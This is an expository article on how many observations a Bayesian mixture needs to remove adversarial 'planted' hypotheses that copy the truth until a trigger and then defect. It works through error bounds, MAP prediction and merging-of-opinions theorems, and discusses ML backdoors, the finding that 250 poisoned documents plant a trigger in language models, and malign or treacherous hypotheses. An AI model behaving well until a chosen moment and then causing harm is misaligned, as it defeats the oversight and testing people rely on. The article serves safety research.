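# How much data it takes to drive adversarial hypotheses out of a learned mixture

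## What is a planted hypothesis, and why is it hard to remove?

In Bayesian prediction, a learner divides its belief among many candidate theories and forecasts with their weighted average. After each observation, it shifts belief towards the theories that had given that observation a high probability. A theory that is often wrong quickly loses its share, but one that is right about everything up to a chosen moment and then makes one harmful forecast is harder to remove, because the learner has no evidence against it before that moment. AI safety researchers use Bayesian prediction as an idealised model of machine learning, in which such a theory represents a system that behaves well until an important moment and then causes harm.

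### Hypotheses, weights and odds

A hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next observation, given what the learner has seen. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, works with sequences of zeros and ones, where a hypothesis (called a "predictor") maps every finite string of past bits to a probability for the next one. The rule can change over time, so "give 1 a probability of 3/4" is a hypothesis, and so is "give 1 a probability of 3/4, except at step 100".

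The learner starts by giving each hypothesis *i* on its list a positive prior weight *w(i)*, with the weights summing to one. Its forecast is the mixture, which is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The results are the posterior weights. Some learners instead forecast with only the hypothesis of highest posterior weight, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) prediction.

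Individual weights are awkward to follow, since each depends on all the others through the rescaling. Posterior odds, one hypothesis's weight divided by another's, are easier, because the rescaling cancels:

$$\frac{w(i\mid x_{1:t})}{w(j\mid x_{1:t})}=\frac{w(i)}{w(j)}\times\frac{p_i(x_{1:t})}{p_j(x_{1:t})}$$

Here $p_i(x_{1:t})$ is the probability that hypothesis *i* gave to the first *t* observations, which is the product of its forecasts at each step. When two hypotheses give an observation the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is one, so the odds between the hypotheses don't change.

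Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each observation adds a term to the log odds of the true hypothesis (the one that matches the process generating the data) against a wrong one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) write that, for independent observations, the log odds start at their prior value and rise with each observation by, on average, the KL divergence between the two hypotheses. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a gain of one bit doubles the odds.

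All of this assumes that the list includes a true hypothesis with positive prior weight. This assumption is called realizability, and the bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove depend on it. The strength of this assumption depends on the list. Sterkenburg considers the list of all computable hypotheses, which is about as broad as a list can be, and points out that even assuming the truth is on this list restricts how nature may generate the data. The case where no hypothesis on the list is true is called misspecification.

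### A small update by hand

Suppose a source emits a 1 with probability 3/4 and a 0 with probability 1/4, independently at each step. The learner has three hypotheses:

- The true one gives 1 a probability of 3/4 at every step. Prior weight 0.4.
- The erring one has the numbers the wrong way round and gives 1 a probability of 1/4. Prior weight 0.4.
- The planted one copies the truth at every step except the hundredth, where it gives 1 a probability of zero. Prior weight 0.2.

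The first bit is a 1. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a 1 gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.55. Dividing by that sum gives posterior weights of 0.545, 0.182 and 0.273. The bit cuts the erring hypothesis's weight by more than half but leaves the odds of the true hypothesis against the planted one at 2 to 1.

| Observations so far | True | Erring | Planted | Odds, true to planted |
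| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 (a one) | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.273 | 2 to 1 |
| 8 (six ones) | 0.661 | 0.008 | 0.331 | 2 to 1 |
| 99 (74 ones) | 0.667 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.333 | 2 to 1 |

Each 1 triples the odds of the true hypothesis against the erring one, and each 0 divides them by three. Ones are three times as common as zeros, so the log odds rise by an average of ½ ln 3, or about 0.55 nats (0.79 bits), per observation. Eight typical bits, six ones and two zeros, multiply the odds by 81.

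The same data that drive out the erring hypothesis raise the planted hypothesis's weight from 0.20 to 0.33. The planted hypothesis gains one third of the weight the erring one loses, and the true hypothesis gains the other two thirds. If the exception came at step one million instead of step 100, the planted hypothesis would keep its higher weight for longer, but nothing else would change.

At step 100 the mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.50, while the true probability is 0.75. If a 1 arrives, the planted hypothesis drops to zero weight. But one time in four a 0 arrives. The planted hypothesis gave the 0 a probability of 1 and the true one gave it only 1/4, so the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the planted hypothesis. Because the two hypotheses agree at every later step, those odds never change. Bengio and colleagues construct a similar pair, a true hypothesis and a rival that differ only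 on the first bit. An unlucky first bit lowers the weight of the true hypothesis, and no later data restore it.

A planted hypothesis imitates the truth so that it can give harmful predictions at chosen points. Its trigger is the moment or input at which it departs from the truth, and selective defection is its pattern of agreeing everywhere else. Other writers call such hypotheses "malign", "treacherous" or "deceptive". *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* uses "malign hypothesis" for anything that produces catastrophic output, whatever goes on inside it. That definition suits a question about data because the update depends only on the probabilities a hypothesis gives.

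The odds can get stuck even when no one has bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis about when harm has occurred with a hypothesis about when harm is recorded as having occurred. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however many incidents the learner sees. If the recording ever fails, the learner observes the faulty record, and the evidence starts to favour the wrong hypothesis.

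### Weight, error and harm

During the first 99 steps of the example, the planted hypothesis's weight is a poor measure of the danger. The hypothesis holds up to a third of the total weight but adds no error, because its forecasts are the true ones. The mixture's worst forecasts in this period come at the start, when the erring hypothesis pulls the probability of a 1 down to 0.55.

The mixture's total log loss (the sum of −log of the probability it gave to each thing that happened) exceeds that of any hypothesis *i* by at most −log *w(i)*, on every sequence and at every length. Because hypothesis *i* is one of the terms in the average, the mixture gives any sequence at least *w(i)* times the probability that hypothesis *i* gives it, and taking negative logarithms yields the bound. Sterkenburg presents this as the sense in which the mixture is optimal. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian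 Sequence Prediction*, Hutter also proves that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones, and that its total loss is bounded if the total loss of a forecaster who knows the truth is bounded.

For a true hypothesis with prior weight 0.4, the mixture's total loss over all time is limited to 0.92 nats. In the example, the mixture loses 0.51 nats while ruling out the erring hypothesis. If the hundredth bit is a 1, it loses another 0.41 nats to the planted hypothesis, which brings the total to 0.92. The theorem allows this defection because it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. A trained network that only approximates the mixture has further error, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) points out that this error may be concentrated in particular situations.

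MAP prediction has a much worse error bound than the mixture. A commenter in the online discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* considers a true hypothesis with prior weight 1/*N* and rivals that each err at a different step. If the learner always happens to be following the rival that is about to fail, it can take around *N* steps to eliminate them all. When *N* is 1,000, the learner can make roughly a thousand mistakes, while the mixture's total excess loss is at most 6.9 nats.

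Harm is a third quantity, and it depends on what someone does with a forecast. The mixture's forecast has nearly the same error at step 1 (0.20) as at step 100 (0.25). Suppose nobody uses the forecast at step 1, but at step 100 an operator shuts off a cooling pump if the forecast probability of a 1 is below 0.6. The first error has no effect, but the second leads the operator to shut off the pump. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat harm as a separate yes-or-no variable, and each hypothesis estimates its probability for a given action in a given context. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes the worry in terms of generalization (a trained system's accuracy on new inputs), noting that a guarantee that errors are very rare still allows one at a very important time. A planner can usually tolerate rare errors that occur at random, but may not be able to tolerate rare errors that an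 adversary has placed.

A small weight limits the error at each step. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can shift any single forecast by at most one part in a million, which is close to harmless for somebody who only reads the forecasts. The risk is greater when another system optimizes against the mixture. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that pursues reward while a penalty keeps it close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy. Such an agent can exploit odd possibilities to which the imitator gives a very low but nonzero probability. One mistake may also be enough to cause harm where the world does not reset. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) starts from the observation that a single mistake can lead to completely different events, and its learner asks a human for help when its leading hypotheses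 disagree.

### Where planted hypotheses come from

The clearest source of a planted hypothesis is an attacker who controls which hypotheses the learner can choose from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a service provider to train a classifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they show that a malicious provider can return a classifier that appears to behave normally but lets the provider change its answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

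Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn the idea into a game with exact rules. The attacker picks a function *f*, chance picks a trigger *x\**, and the attacker then picks a second function *f\** that differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs but does differ at *x\**. That is selective defection with a number attached. If ε is one in a million, a thousand random test inputs have at most one chance in a thousand of hitting any point where the two functions disagree. (The defender in the game has a better option than random testing, namely to examine each input as it arrives, and the random choice of trigger is what gives that defence a chance.)

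An attacker can also plant a hypothesis by poisoning the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. An ideal Bayesian would show something similar, since clean text without the trigger phrase is not evidence about what follows the phrase.

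An adversarial hypothesis may also arise without anyone planting it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that a rich enough class of hypotheses will contain some that pursue goals of their own, and that some of these will score very well on the training objective. A powerful search keeps whatever scores best, so it may return one of them. It is disputed whether this already happens under the broadest prior in the literature, which weights every computer program by its length. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that it does, while *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* gives the argument some credence but keeps many reservations.

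### The alignment question

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. Much of the theoretical work on planted hypotheses concerns whether a finite amount of data can provably make their weight small. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* locates the core of the problem in the lack of a safety proof that one might naively expect learning theory to supply. The expectation is understandable, because the standard theorems come close. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues show that the weight of the true hypothesis tends to one. However, their theorem gives no bound on how many observations this takes. It also assumes that each hypothesis is a single distribution that holds at every step, which excludes a hypothesis that waits until step 100 to behave differently. Once they allow hypotheses that change over time, they can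 guarantee only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior value. In the three-hypothesis example, with δ at 0.05, that floor is 0.02, so the planted hypothesis may hold nearly all the remaining weight.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor in the first place. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are sparse among the possible ones and that training does not concentrate on them too strongly. The paper argues that they are sparse because causing serious harm would take many separate answers that all understate the danger and fit together, a pattern that random initialization seldom produces. That seems plausible for elaborate schemes, but the paper limits its result to dangers that need many coordinated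 deviations, and a planted hypothesis may need only one to cause harm.

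## How fast does data remove a hypothesis that errs regularly?

A hypothesis that errs regularly loses weight at a steady rate, as the erring one did in the three-hypothesis example. The amount of data needed to remove it depends on how much more weight it starts with than the true hypothesis and how much worse its forecasts are. For independent data, a short formula gives this amount.

### Independent data

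Suppose that every observation comes independently from the same true distribution *p\**, while a rival hypothesis assigns every observation the distribution *p*. Let $D_t$ be the logarithm of the posterior odds of the truth against the rival after *t* observations. The update rule for the odds, written in logarithms, is

$$D_t=\ln\frac{w^*}{w}+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ln\frac{p^*(x_s)}{p(x_s)}$$

where *w\** and *w* are the two prior weights. Each term in the sum depends on a single observation, so the terms are independent and follow the same distribution. This makes $D_t$ a random walk. It starts at the log prior odds, steps up when the truth gave the observation a higher probability than the rival did, and steps down when the rival gave the higher one. The average step is

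$$\sum_x p^*(x)\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)}$$

which is the KL divergence between the truth and the rival. It is positive unless the two distributions are identical, so the walk drifts upwards against any rival that differs from the truth at all.

After *t* observations the walk has risen by *t* times the KL divergence on average. To reach some target odds, it must first make up the rival's head start and then climb to the target:

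$$t\approx\frac{\ln(\text{prior disadvantage})+\ln(\text{target odds})}{\text{KL}}$$

If a rival hypothesis starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the truth's prior weight and the KL divergence is 0.1 nats per observation, it takes about 760 observations to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the truth. The rival's prior advantage is 69.3 nats, and the target odds add 6.9 nats. Dividing the total of 76.2 nats by 0.1 gives the number of observations.

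A divergence of 0.1 nats is not large. If a source emits a 1 with probability 0.75, a rival hypothesis that assigns probability 0.53 has about this divergence. Two normal distributions with the same spread have this divergence when their means are 0.45 standard deviations apart.

| Rival's head start | KL per observation | Target odds | Observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 nats | 1,000 to 1 | 69 |
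| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.1 nats | 1,000 to 1 | 762 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.1 nats | 1,000,000 to 1 | 831 |
| 2²⁰⁰ | 0.1 nats | 1,000 to 1 | 1,455 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.001 nats | 1,000 to 1 | 76,222 |

The prior disadvantage and the target affect the required number of observations only through their logarithms, so even a disadvantage of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) takes fewer than 700 observations to overcome. Doubling the disadvantage adds seven more. The divergence matters far more, because halving it doubles the total number of observations required. A hypothesis that errs only at chosen points has a divergence of zero at every other step, so the formula gives no useful number for it.

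The formula describes the average path, and actual paths scatter around it. For the rival that puts the probability of a 1 at 0.53, each 1 adds about 0.35 nats and each 0 takes away about 0.63. The time to reach the target therefore varies by a little over 100 observations either way. After 1,000 observations the odds exceed 1,000 to 1 with more than 95% probability. Bengio and colleagues note that the central limit theorem would give guaranteed rates of this kind if the variance of the steps has the same finite upper limit for all rivals.

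No method could do much better than Bayesian updating here. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) studies tests that collect independent observations until they can reject a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever rejecting it must be at most α. Every such test needs at least ln(1/α)/KL observations on average, and a test that Abraham Wald introduced in 1945 comes close to this minimum when α is small. Wald's test stops as soon as the data are 1/α times as probable under the alternative as under the hypothesis being tested. A Bayesian who waits for odds of 1,000 to 1 against a rival with a head start of 2¹⁰⁰ is running Wald's test with 1/α equal to 1,000 × 2¹⁰⁰. Any method with so low a chance of wrongly rejecting the rival therefore needs at least 762 observations on average.

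The same minimum applies when there is a set of rivals to reject, with the divergence to the nearest rival in the denominator. A test needs somewhat more data if the truth may lie arbitrarily close to the rivals, for example when testing whether an average is above zero and it may be only barely above. Agrawal and colleagues show that for some sequence of ever closer cases, the number of observations must grow at least as fast as (1/KL) ln ln(1/KL). The ln ln factor grows extremely slowly, so the number of observations still depends mainly on 1/KL.

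### A bound that needs no independence

Most data worth predicting are not independent. Each word of a text depends on the words before it, and a rival hypothesis may predict well in one passage and badly in another. The walk still exists, but its drift changes with the history, so dividing by a single divergence no longer gives the time needed to remove the hypothesis.

In 1978, Ray Solomonoff proved a bound that avoids this difficulty by adding up the mixture's errors instead of measuring how quickly a particular rival loses weight. He restates the theorem for sequences of bits in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, and Hutter gives it for any finite set of symbols in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The only assumption is that the true hypothesis has a positive prior weight *w* in the mixture.

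As in the log-loss bound that Sterkenburg gives, the proof starts from the fact that the truth is one term of the mixture. Writing *m* for the mixture's probability, for every sequence of *n* observations,

$$m(x_{1:n})\ \ge\ w\,p^*(x_{1:n})$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p^*(x_{1:n})}{m(x_{1:n})}\ \le\ \ln\frac1w$$

The next step is to average both sides over the sequences that the true process generates. The probability of a sequence is the product of the forecasts made along the way, so the logarithm on the left splits into one term per step. Given the history so far, the average of each term is the KL divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's forecast at that step. Therefore

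$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}_t\big]\ \le\ \ln\frac1w\qquad\text{for every } n$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain *n*, so the bound holds for any amount of data. With *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's expected errors add up to at most 69.3 nats, or 100 bits, over an unlimited stream of data. The bound depends only on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, so it holds even if there are infinitely many rivals and an adversary designed every one.

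The KL divergence at each step is at least as large as the sum of the squared differences between the true and the forecast probabilities, so those squares also add up to at most ln(1/*w*). (Solomonoff's version has an extra factor of one half because he counts only the error in the probability of a 1.) Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, conclude from this that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for a symbol is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/*w*)/ε². For *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, that is about 6,900 steps, and the chance of more than 139,000 such steps is below 5%.

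This bound and the random walk agree where both apply. Suppose the list contains only the truth and the rival with a head start of 2¹⁰⁰, so that the truth's prior weight is almost exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For roughly the first 690 observations, the rival holds nearly all the weight, so the mixture's forecasts are close to the rival's. Each forecast adds about 0.1 nats of error, for a total of 69 nats. The mixture then switches to the truth within a few dozen observations and makes almost no further error.

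The truth's current weight also bounds the expected future error. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of *p\** to *m* on the data so far equals the truth's current weight divided by its prior weight. Restarting the proof with the current weights as the prior shows that the expected future error is at most the logarithm of one over the truth's current weight. In the three-hypothesis example, the truth's weight after 99 bits is 2/3, so the bound is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. The planted hypothesis adds exactly this much to the mixture's error if a 1 arrives at step 100.

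A common choice of prior gives each hypothesis the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its forecasts. The learner's total expected error is then at most the *K* of the true hypothesis, so it can be as high as 1,000 bits if the truth takes a 1,000-bit program to describe. Solomonoff points out that *K* depends on the programming language. A researcher can lower the limit by building useful concepts into the language as short commands, which shortens the program for the truth.

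Hutter shows that a limit still holds when the truth is not on the list, provided the list contains a hypothesis whose total divergence from the truth, over all time, is at most *c*. The limit becomes ln(1/*w*) + *c*, where *w* is now the weight of that hypothesis. This condition is demanding because a hypothesis that is off by a fixed amount at every step has an infinite total divergence. The proof also requires *w* to be positive, so it does not carry over directly to a continuous range of hypotheses. In that case, no single hypothesis has positive weight, and the limit grows slowly with the amount of data.

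### From forecasts to mistakes

The bound is easiest to see in the deterministic case, where each hypothesis predicts one sequence of bits and a single wrong prediction eliminates it. The learner predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it. If that bit is wrong, the hypotheses that predicted it held at least half of the remaining weight, and all of them are eliminated. Each mistake therefore at least halves the remaining weight (before rescaling). This weight starts at 1 and never falls below *w*, the true hypothesis's initial weight, because the true hypothesis is never eliminated. So the learner makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes, which is 100 when *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the sequence is and however many rival hypotheses there are.

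No method can improve on this in the worst case. Hutter considers a list of 2ⁿ sequences, one beginning with each possible string of *n* bits, and gives each sequence weight *w* = 2⁻ⁿ. For any deterministic predictor, the list includes a sequence on which all of the first *n* predictions are wrong. The predictor therefore makes *n* = log₂(1/*w*) mistakes in those steps.

When a source is random, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes, so only the learner's extra mistakes count. If the source emits a 1 three quarters of the time, the informed forecaster always guesses 1 and makes about 250,000 mistakes in a million steps. For a learner with *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, Hutter's general bound allows about 8,400 more. This allowance grows with the square root of the informed forecaster's mistakes, so the excess per step shrinks towards zero. When the true probability stays well away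 from one half, a sharper bound limits the total excess to a finite number, which is about 1,100 in this example.

Hutter also uses the theory to bound how long it takes to make a profit on average. In one example, a dealer rolls one of two dice each round, following a fixed rule that the player doesn't know. One die has two black faces and four white ones, and the other has the reverse. The player stakes $3 on a colour and receives $5 for a correct guess. Someone who knew the rule would make 33 cents a round on average. A player who bets according to the mixture has a positive expected total profit after at most about 229 rounds for each bit in the shortest program for the dealer's rule. If that program takes 100 bits, the bound is about 23,000 rounds. The bound is so large because the average profit per round is small compared with the random variation in winnings.

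Profits can make up for losses in a betting game, but they may not elsewhere. Hutter's loss bound assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1, which one can always arrange by dividing by the largest possible loss. If that loss is a catastrophe, a catastrophe counts as 1. For *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and an informed forecaster who would lose nothing, the bound on the learner's expected total loss is then 139 catastrophes. The theorem still holds, but the bound is too weak to rely on for safety.

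### When the errors arrive

A limit on total error does not set a time by which errors must stop. Suppose the majority learner with *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has made 40 mistakes in its first thousand steps and none in the next billion. The surviving weight may still be as high as 2⁻⁴⁰, so 60 more mistakes are possible. The billion correct predictions have lowered that number only if they also eliminated rivals.

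Solomonoff concludes that because the total error is finite however long the data, the error on individual bits must fall faster than 1/*n*. Poland and Hutter correctly object that this doesn't follow, since the errors need not decrease steadily. For example, the squared error could be 1/*k*² at step 2ᵏ, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero at every other step. The total is then finite (about 1.64), but the squared error is 1/100 at step 1,024, about ten times as large as 1/*n*, and 1/400 at step 2²⁰, more than 2,000 times as large. Solomonoff's conclusion holds only if the errors shrink steadily, which an adversary would prevent.

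Solomonoff gives an example in which errors occur late without any adversary. A user asks a prediction system many questions about algebra until its average error is small, then switches to linguistics, where nobody would expect the errors to stay small. Solomonoff attributes this to a sudden increase in *K*, because a process that can answer questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions. One can also say that the true process had the longer description all along. The algebra questions eliminated hypotheses that were wrong about algebra but left the odds unchanged among hypotheses that differed only about linguistics. Most of the error that the bound permits for linguistics could therefore still occur when the subject changed.

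### Predicting with the leading hypothesis alone

The guarantees above apply to the mixture, but running every hypothesis at once usually takes too much computation. The common alternative is MAP prediction, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Poland and Hutter study this method under the name minimum description length, since that hypothesis also gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. They call the method "omnipresent in machine learning". Training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with the finished network is roughly an instance of it.

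MAP prediction also converges to the truth when the truth is on the list, but the limit on its total error is exponentially larger. The mixture's squared errors add up to at most ln(1/*w*), while Poland and Hutter prove a limit of 21/*w* for MAP prediction. They also analyse a version that takes more computation because it finds a new best hypothesis for each possible next symbol. When its forecasts are rescaled to sum to one, its limit is 1/*w* + ln(1/*w*). With *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's limit is about 69, while 1/*w* is about 10³⁰.

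When the hypotheses are deterministic, each mistake removes at least half of the surviving weight if the learner predicts by weighted majority, but may remove only one hypothesis if the learner follows whichever has the most weight. The learner then moves on to the hypothesis with the next most weight. A hypothesis can lead only if its prior weight is at least *w*, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Since the weights sum to one, at most 1/*w* hypotheses qualify, and in the worst case the learner has to go through all of them.

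Poland and Hutter give an exact construction for the earlier example, in which rivals fail one at a time. The true sequence is all ones, and there are *N* − 1 rivals, each with the same weight as the truth. Rival *k* predicts ones before step *k* and zeros from then on, so it fails at step *k*. The result doesn't depend on how the learner breaks ties if each rival instead has very slightly more weight than the one that fails after it, and the truth has the least. The rival about to fail then always has the most weight, so with *N* = 1,000, the MAP learner is wrong 999 times in a row.

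The mixture sees the same data and does far better:

| Step | Hypotheses left before the step | Mixture's probability of a 0 | Mixture's total log loss so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 nats |
| 500 | 501 | 0.002 | 0.69 nats |
| 900 | 101 | 0.01 | 2.3 nats |
| 990 | 11 | 0.09 | 4.6 nats |
| 999 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.9 nats |

At each step only one surviving rival predicts a 0, and the other hypotheses outvote it until step 999, when a single rival remains against the truth. A weighted majority therefore makes at most one mistake, at that step. The total loss is ln 1,000, the most the bound allows. Each rival that drops out leaves fewer hypotheses to outvote the next one, so two thirds of the loss comes in the last 99 steps, and the worst forecast comes at step 999, after the majority has been right 998 times.

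MAP prediction can also become far too confident. In an example from Poland and Hutter, a learner predicts tosses of a fair coin using two equally weighted hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it always lands on 0. If the first toss is a 0, the second hypothesis becomes the more probable one, so the MAP learner assigns probability 0 to a 1 on the next toss. The mixture still assigns it a probability of 1/6.

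The exponential gap does not always matter in practice. Poland and Hutter show that it can appear even with independent data, using a fair coin and a list of rivals whose biases are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The total error of MAP prediction again grows in proportion to the number of rivals, but it consists of many tiny errors that shrink roughly as 1/*n* for a very long time, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable. For independent data in general, later proofs they cite show that the error at each step falls quickly, provided the prior weights fall off fast enough down the list. The list with 999 failures in a row requires hypotheses that change their predictions at a set time.

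Michael Cohen and Paul Christiano disagree about how often the leading hypotheses would fail one at a time. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argues that early in learning, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth will be wrong about any given observation. If so, each observation halves the number of hypotheses ahead of the truth, and a MAP learner gets past 2¹⁰⁰ of them in about 100 steps. Christiano replies that this phase must end if the list contains any treacherous hypotheses, because a competent one would err less than once in any feasible amount of training. Cohen's argument is plausible for hypotheses that are bad at prediction, which ordinary data remove quickly under either method. It is much less reassuring about the hypotheses that remain afterwards, because those have predicted the data correctly so far.

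## What do the merging-of-opinions theorems guarantee?

The merging-of-opinions theorems give conditions under which two forecasters who see the same data come to agree about the entire future. The limit on the mixture's total error applies to its forecasts of the next observation, but many important questions concern a much longer period, such as whether a pump will ever fail. Suppose the pump has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, and a forecaster puts that chance at zero. Each daily forecast is almost perfect, but the true chance of a failure over 10,000 days is 63%, and the forecaster still puts it at zero.

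### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the original theorem in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Let *p\** be the true process and *m* the forecaster. After *t* observations, compare the probabilities that the two give to every event *A* in the future, however remote, and take the largest gap:

$$d_t=\sup_A\big|\,p^*(A\mid x_{1:t})-m(A\mid x_{1:t})\,\big|$$

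This quantity is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two agree about everything and 1 if they disagree completely about some event. The theorem is that if

$$m(A)=0\ \text{ implies }\ p^*(A)=0\quad\text{for every event }A,$$

then $d_t$ tends to zero with probability one under the true process. The condition on *A* is absolute continuity. It means that the forecaster gives some positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality.

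Absolute continuity is easy to violate. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, considers two people watching the same coin, one certain that it lands heads 30% of the time and the other that it does so 75% of the time. Each gives probability one to a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible. The distance between their beliefs starts at 1 and stays at 1 after any number of tosses.

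A mixture that contains the truth always satisfies the condition. If the truth has prior weight *w*, the mixture gives every event at least *w* times its true probability, as in the proof of the error bound, so it gives zero probability only to events whose true probability is zero. The theorem therefore holds for any positive *w* and any number of rivals, including a truth with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ among infinitely many planted hypotheses.

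### Why the forecasts converge

The proof in QuantEcon tracks the ratio of the probabilities that *p\** and *m* gave to the data so far. For a mixture, this ratio equals the truth's current weight $w_t$ divided by its prior weight, so we can track the weight instead.

If the observations came from the mixture, the truth's expected weight after the next observation would equal its weight now. This would make the weight a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A martingale that never goes below zero must converge, because it cannot keep swinging by a fixed amount forever, so the truth's weight approaches some limit $w_\infty$. By absolute continuity, the weight also converges under the real process, where the limit is positive.

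A settled weight implies agreement about the future because of an identity, written here for mixtures:

$$d_t=\frac{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\,|w_\infty-w_t|\ \big|\ x_{1:t}\big]}{2\,w_t}$$

The numerator is the expected size, under the mixture, of the future change in the truth's weight. Future data can change that weight only if the truth and its rivals assign different probabilities to those data. The distance shrinks to zero as the expected size of the change does.

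In the three-hypothesis example, the truth's weight is 2/3 after 99 bits. Bit 100 will either raise it to 1 or lower it to 1/3, and no later bit will change it. The weight moves by 1/3 either way, so the distance is 1/3 divided by 4/3, or 0.25. This equals the error in the forecast for bit 100 (0.50 instead of 0.75), which is the only remaining disagreement.

### The whole future or the next few steps

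Strong merging requires agreement about the whole future, while weak merging requires agreement only about the next few observations. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied both to find out when players who learn about each other during a long game settle into an equilibrium. *Compatible Measures and Merging*, by Lehrer and Smorodinsky, relaxes weak merging further to "almost weak merging", which allows the near-term forecasts to differ at a small fraction of times.

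*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) proves that a forecaster who gives every finite sequence a positive probability can merge strongly with the truth only if absolute continuity holds. It also shows that absolute continuity may not be enough without countable additivity, which Blackwell and Dubins assumed. Countable additivity is the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability of their union. Without it, two opinions can agree about every finite sequence and still disagree about infinite ones. A forecaster who averages them merges with neither, because no finite amount of data favours one over the other. The mixtures in this theory are countably additive, so this exception does not affect them.

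Weak merging can occur without absolute continuity. Suppose a coin lands heads 65% of the time and a learner spreads its prior smoothly over all possible biases. The learner's forecast for the next toss converges to 0.65. But the learner gives probability zero to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65, which is certain to happen, so the whole-future distance is always 1. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, point out that a similar obstacle often prevents two Bayesians from merging strongly in problems with infinitely many parameters.

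The forecasts of two learners with smooth priors do merge, but long-range forecasts take far longer to agree than short-range ones. In a QuantEcon example, one learner's prior gives heads a probability of about 11% on the first toss, and the other's gives about 89%. Their forecasts for the next toss come within one percentage point of each other after about 700 tosses. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future takes about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01, by QuantEcon's approximation for a coin with bias 0.65. In 80 simulated sequences, with biases drawn from the first learner's prior, this distance still averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000.

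Next-step forecasts can converge while strong merging fails completely. QuantEcon compares two forecasters of independent, normally distributed observations. One always forecasts a mean of 0, and the other forecasts a mean of 2/√*t* at step *t*. The gap between their forecasts shrinks to zero, but their whole-future distance stays at 1. If the second forecaster's mean is 2/*t* instead, the two merge strongly. Under a theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948, the outcome depends on whether the sum of the squared gaps is finite. The sum is infinite in the first case and about 6.6 in the second.

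### Forecasters without a true process

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no guarantee when each forecaster assigns a tiny probability to something the other rules out. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, describes two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. One gives the first event a probability of one in a million and the second a probability of zero, and the other does the reverse. Absolute continuity then fails in both directions, although the forecasters are nearly identical for most purposes.

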